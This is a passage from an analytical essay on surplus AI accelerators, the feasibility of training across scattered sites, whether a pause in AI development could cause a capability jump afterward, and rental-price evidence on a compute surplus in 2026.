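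### Who could use the surplus?

Secondhand prices are already low enough for small buyers. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found V100s on eBay for $60 in March 2026, down 99.4% since 2018, and A100s for $1,900, down 84%. The paper describes running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on discarded accelerators. If a V100 draws 0.3 kW, a year's electricity costs about $210, more than the chip itself.

Universities, small AI companies and scientific computing centres could use cheap accelerators like these. The newest ones would be harder to resell. Few universities have room for a liquid-cooled rack that draws 150 kW, and its 72 accelerators are designed to work together. A buyer would usually do better to rent the rack where it stands, or buy the whole site from a bankrupt owner.

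Inference suits scattered machines because a request needs only enough accelerators to hold one copy of the model. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators to keep exchanging results. Suppose two sites train a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. One full exchange is 16 trillion bits, which would take 40 seconds to send in one direction over a single 400 Gb/s coherent link, or two seconds over a fibre carrying 8 Tb/s. Training steps often take only seconds, so the slower link would leave the accelerators waiting most of the time. Engineers can let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, though the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing.

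Old dark fibre would be useful to anyone trying to connect surplus clusters, if they could afford the equipment at each end. Mixed hardware would be a bigger problem, because when every machine has to finish a step before any can start the next, the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole system.

Failures would also interrupt the run. At the rate reported for the job on 32,000 accelerators, a run on 100,000 would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. The smaller job was doing useful training 95% to 97% of the time, but it had a skilled team and automatic recovery. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, projects that large systems need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover failures. Surplus machines could at least provide that capacity cheaply.

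A collapse would not necessarily scatter the machines. One intact gigawatt site would hold several times as many accelerators as the 100,000 in that run, so a company that wanted to train a large model would try to rent one big site before trying to connect twenty small ones.

### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Some people who worry about AI safety oppose a pause in AI development because they fear capabilities could jump when it ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains the concern with an imaginary five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban. When it ends, developers can train models with far more computing power, and capabilities jump back to the old trend. Safety researchers have no chance to study the models that would have come in between, and society has less time to adapt.

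AI Impacts found no good example of this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from 21 of its own case studies and a database with 135 entries. It was looking for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then unusually fast growth made possible by better inputs.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years. It did not quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Record-breaking was also a hobby that few people spent much money on, so someone might have used a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

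One graph of optical fibre shows the expected pattern of a pause followed by rapid growth back to the trend, but AI Impacts attributes the pause to the technology itself, because the next generation of systems needed three changes at once.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps after a pause are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and engineers move to other fields while it lasts. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Jet engines improved without demand from very fast cars, which made up almost none of their market, but AI accounts for a large share of the demand for advanced chips. The point about demand is stronger now than when AI Impacts made it in 2023, because data centres now provide 93% of Nvidia's sales.

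The search is weaker evidence than it might seem from the number of graphs, because outside forces have rarely stopped a technology and then let it resume freely. Most of the graphs therefore could not have shown a jump of this kind. The optical industry after 2001 may be a partial example missing from the study. Line rates had mostly caught up by 2010, helped by silicon that other industries had paid for, though this may have been an ordinary step that came late.

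How large a jump the leftover accelerators could support depends on the kind of pause. The invented company from earlier had 40,000 accelerators for training and 60,000 for inference. If it bought none for two years during a collapse, it would have 60,000 to 87,000 left. If inference had also halved, it could use 30,000 to 57,000 for training, which is between 25% fewer and 43% more than before, so old hardware alone would not cause much of a jump.

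If a ban stopped only training, and use of the models grew by 50% a year, the company would need 135,000 accelerators for inference after two years. It would own much more computing power than before the ban, including newer chips, but customers would be using it. To train a much larger model immediately, the company would have to turn those customers away and lose sales. Even so, a sudden jump is more likely than after a collapse, especially if researchers had found better training methods during the ban.

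### Was there a surplus in 2026?

Accelerators were scarce for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Providers had no accelerators left to rent on demand, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In December 2025, Princeton CITP had interpreted weak rental prices as a sign of poor demand for older chips.

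SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, so it benefits from a busy market, but later figures from other sources agree. Between January and October, rents rose 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. These figures come from Ornn data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported. Rents for every model were 9% to 143% higher than steady depreciation over six years would imply. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

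Advertised prices like that one overstate what most customers pay. In the October week when H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, the median advertised price was $3.53. Both prices were still far above the cost of running the chip.

In China, low utilisation in 2025 did not make good accelerators worthless in 2026. Fierce Network reported in 2025 that Chinese data centres were using only 20% to 30% of their AI computing power, that the state had set up a service to sell the excess, and that local governments had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months. By September 2026, SMM was reporting that prices for existing Nvidia hardware in China had surged. US limits on exports of new chips may explain part of the rise, and the idle machines may not have been the ones buyers wanted.

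The most discussed sign of a surplus was Bloomberg's report on 1 July 2026 that Meta was planning a business to sell excess computing power. Reuters could not verify the report and Meta declined to comment, according to CNA's *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI capacity, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg had told shareholders in May that entering the cloud business was "definitely on the table", because other companies asked almost every week to buy access to Meta's models or computing power. SpaceX was already renting its Memphis data centre to Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power*.

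Divergent Compute's *Dark Fiber, Again* (2026), an unsigned newsletter, called "excess AI compute" a confession, arguing that nobody builds a cloud business to sell capacity that already has buyers. Meta is worth watching closely for this reason, since a company that builds more than it needs may have misjudged its own demand. But Meta would be selling capacity in a market with rising prices, unlike the carriers of 2001, which were selling as prices collapsed.

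Meta also needed the money. In the third quarter it invested $34.9 billion, about $2 billion more than its operations brought in, according to Meta (2026). Even so, in October it raised the lower end of its planned 2026 investment from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the upper end at $145 billion, which suggests it did not yet think it had too many machines.
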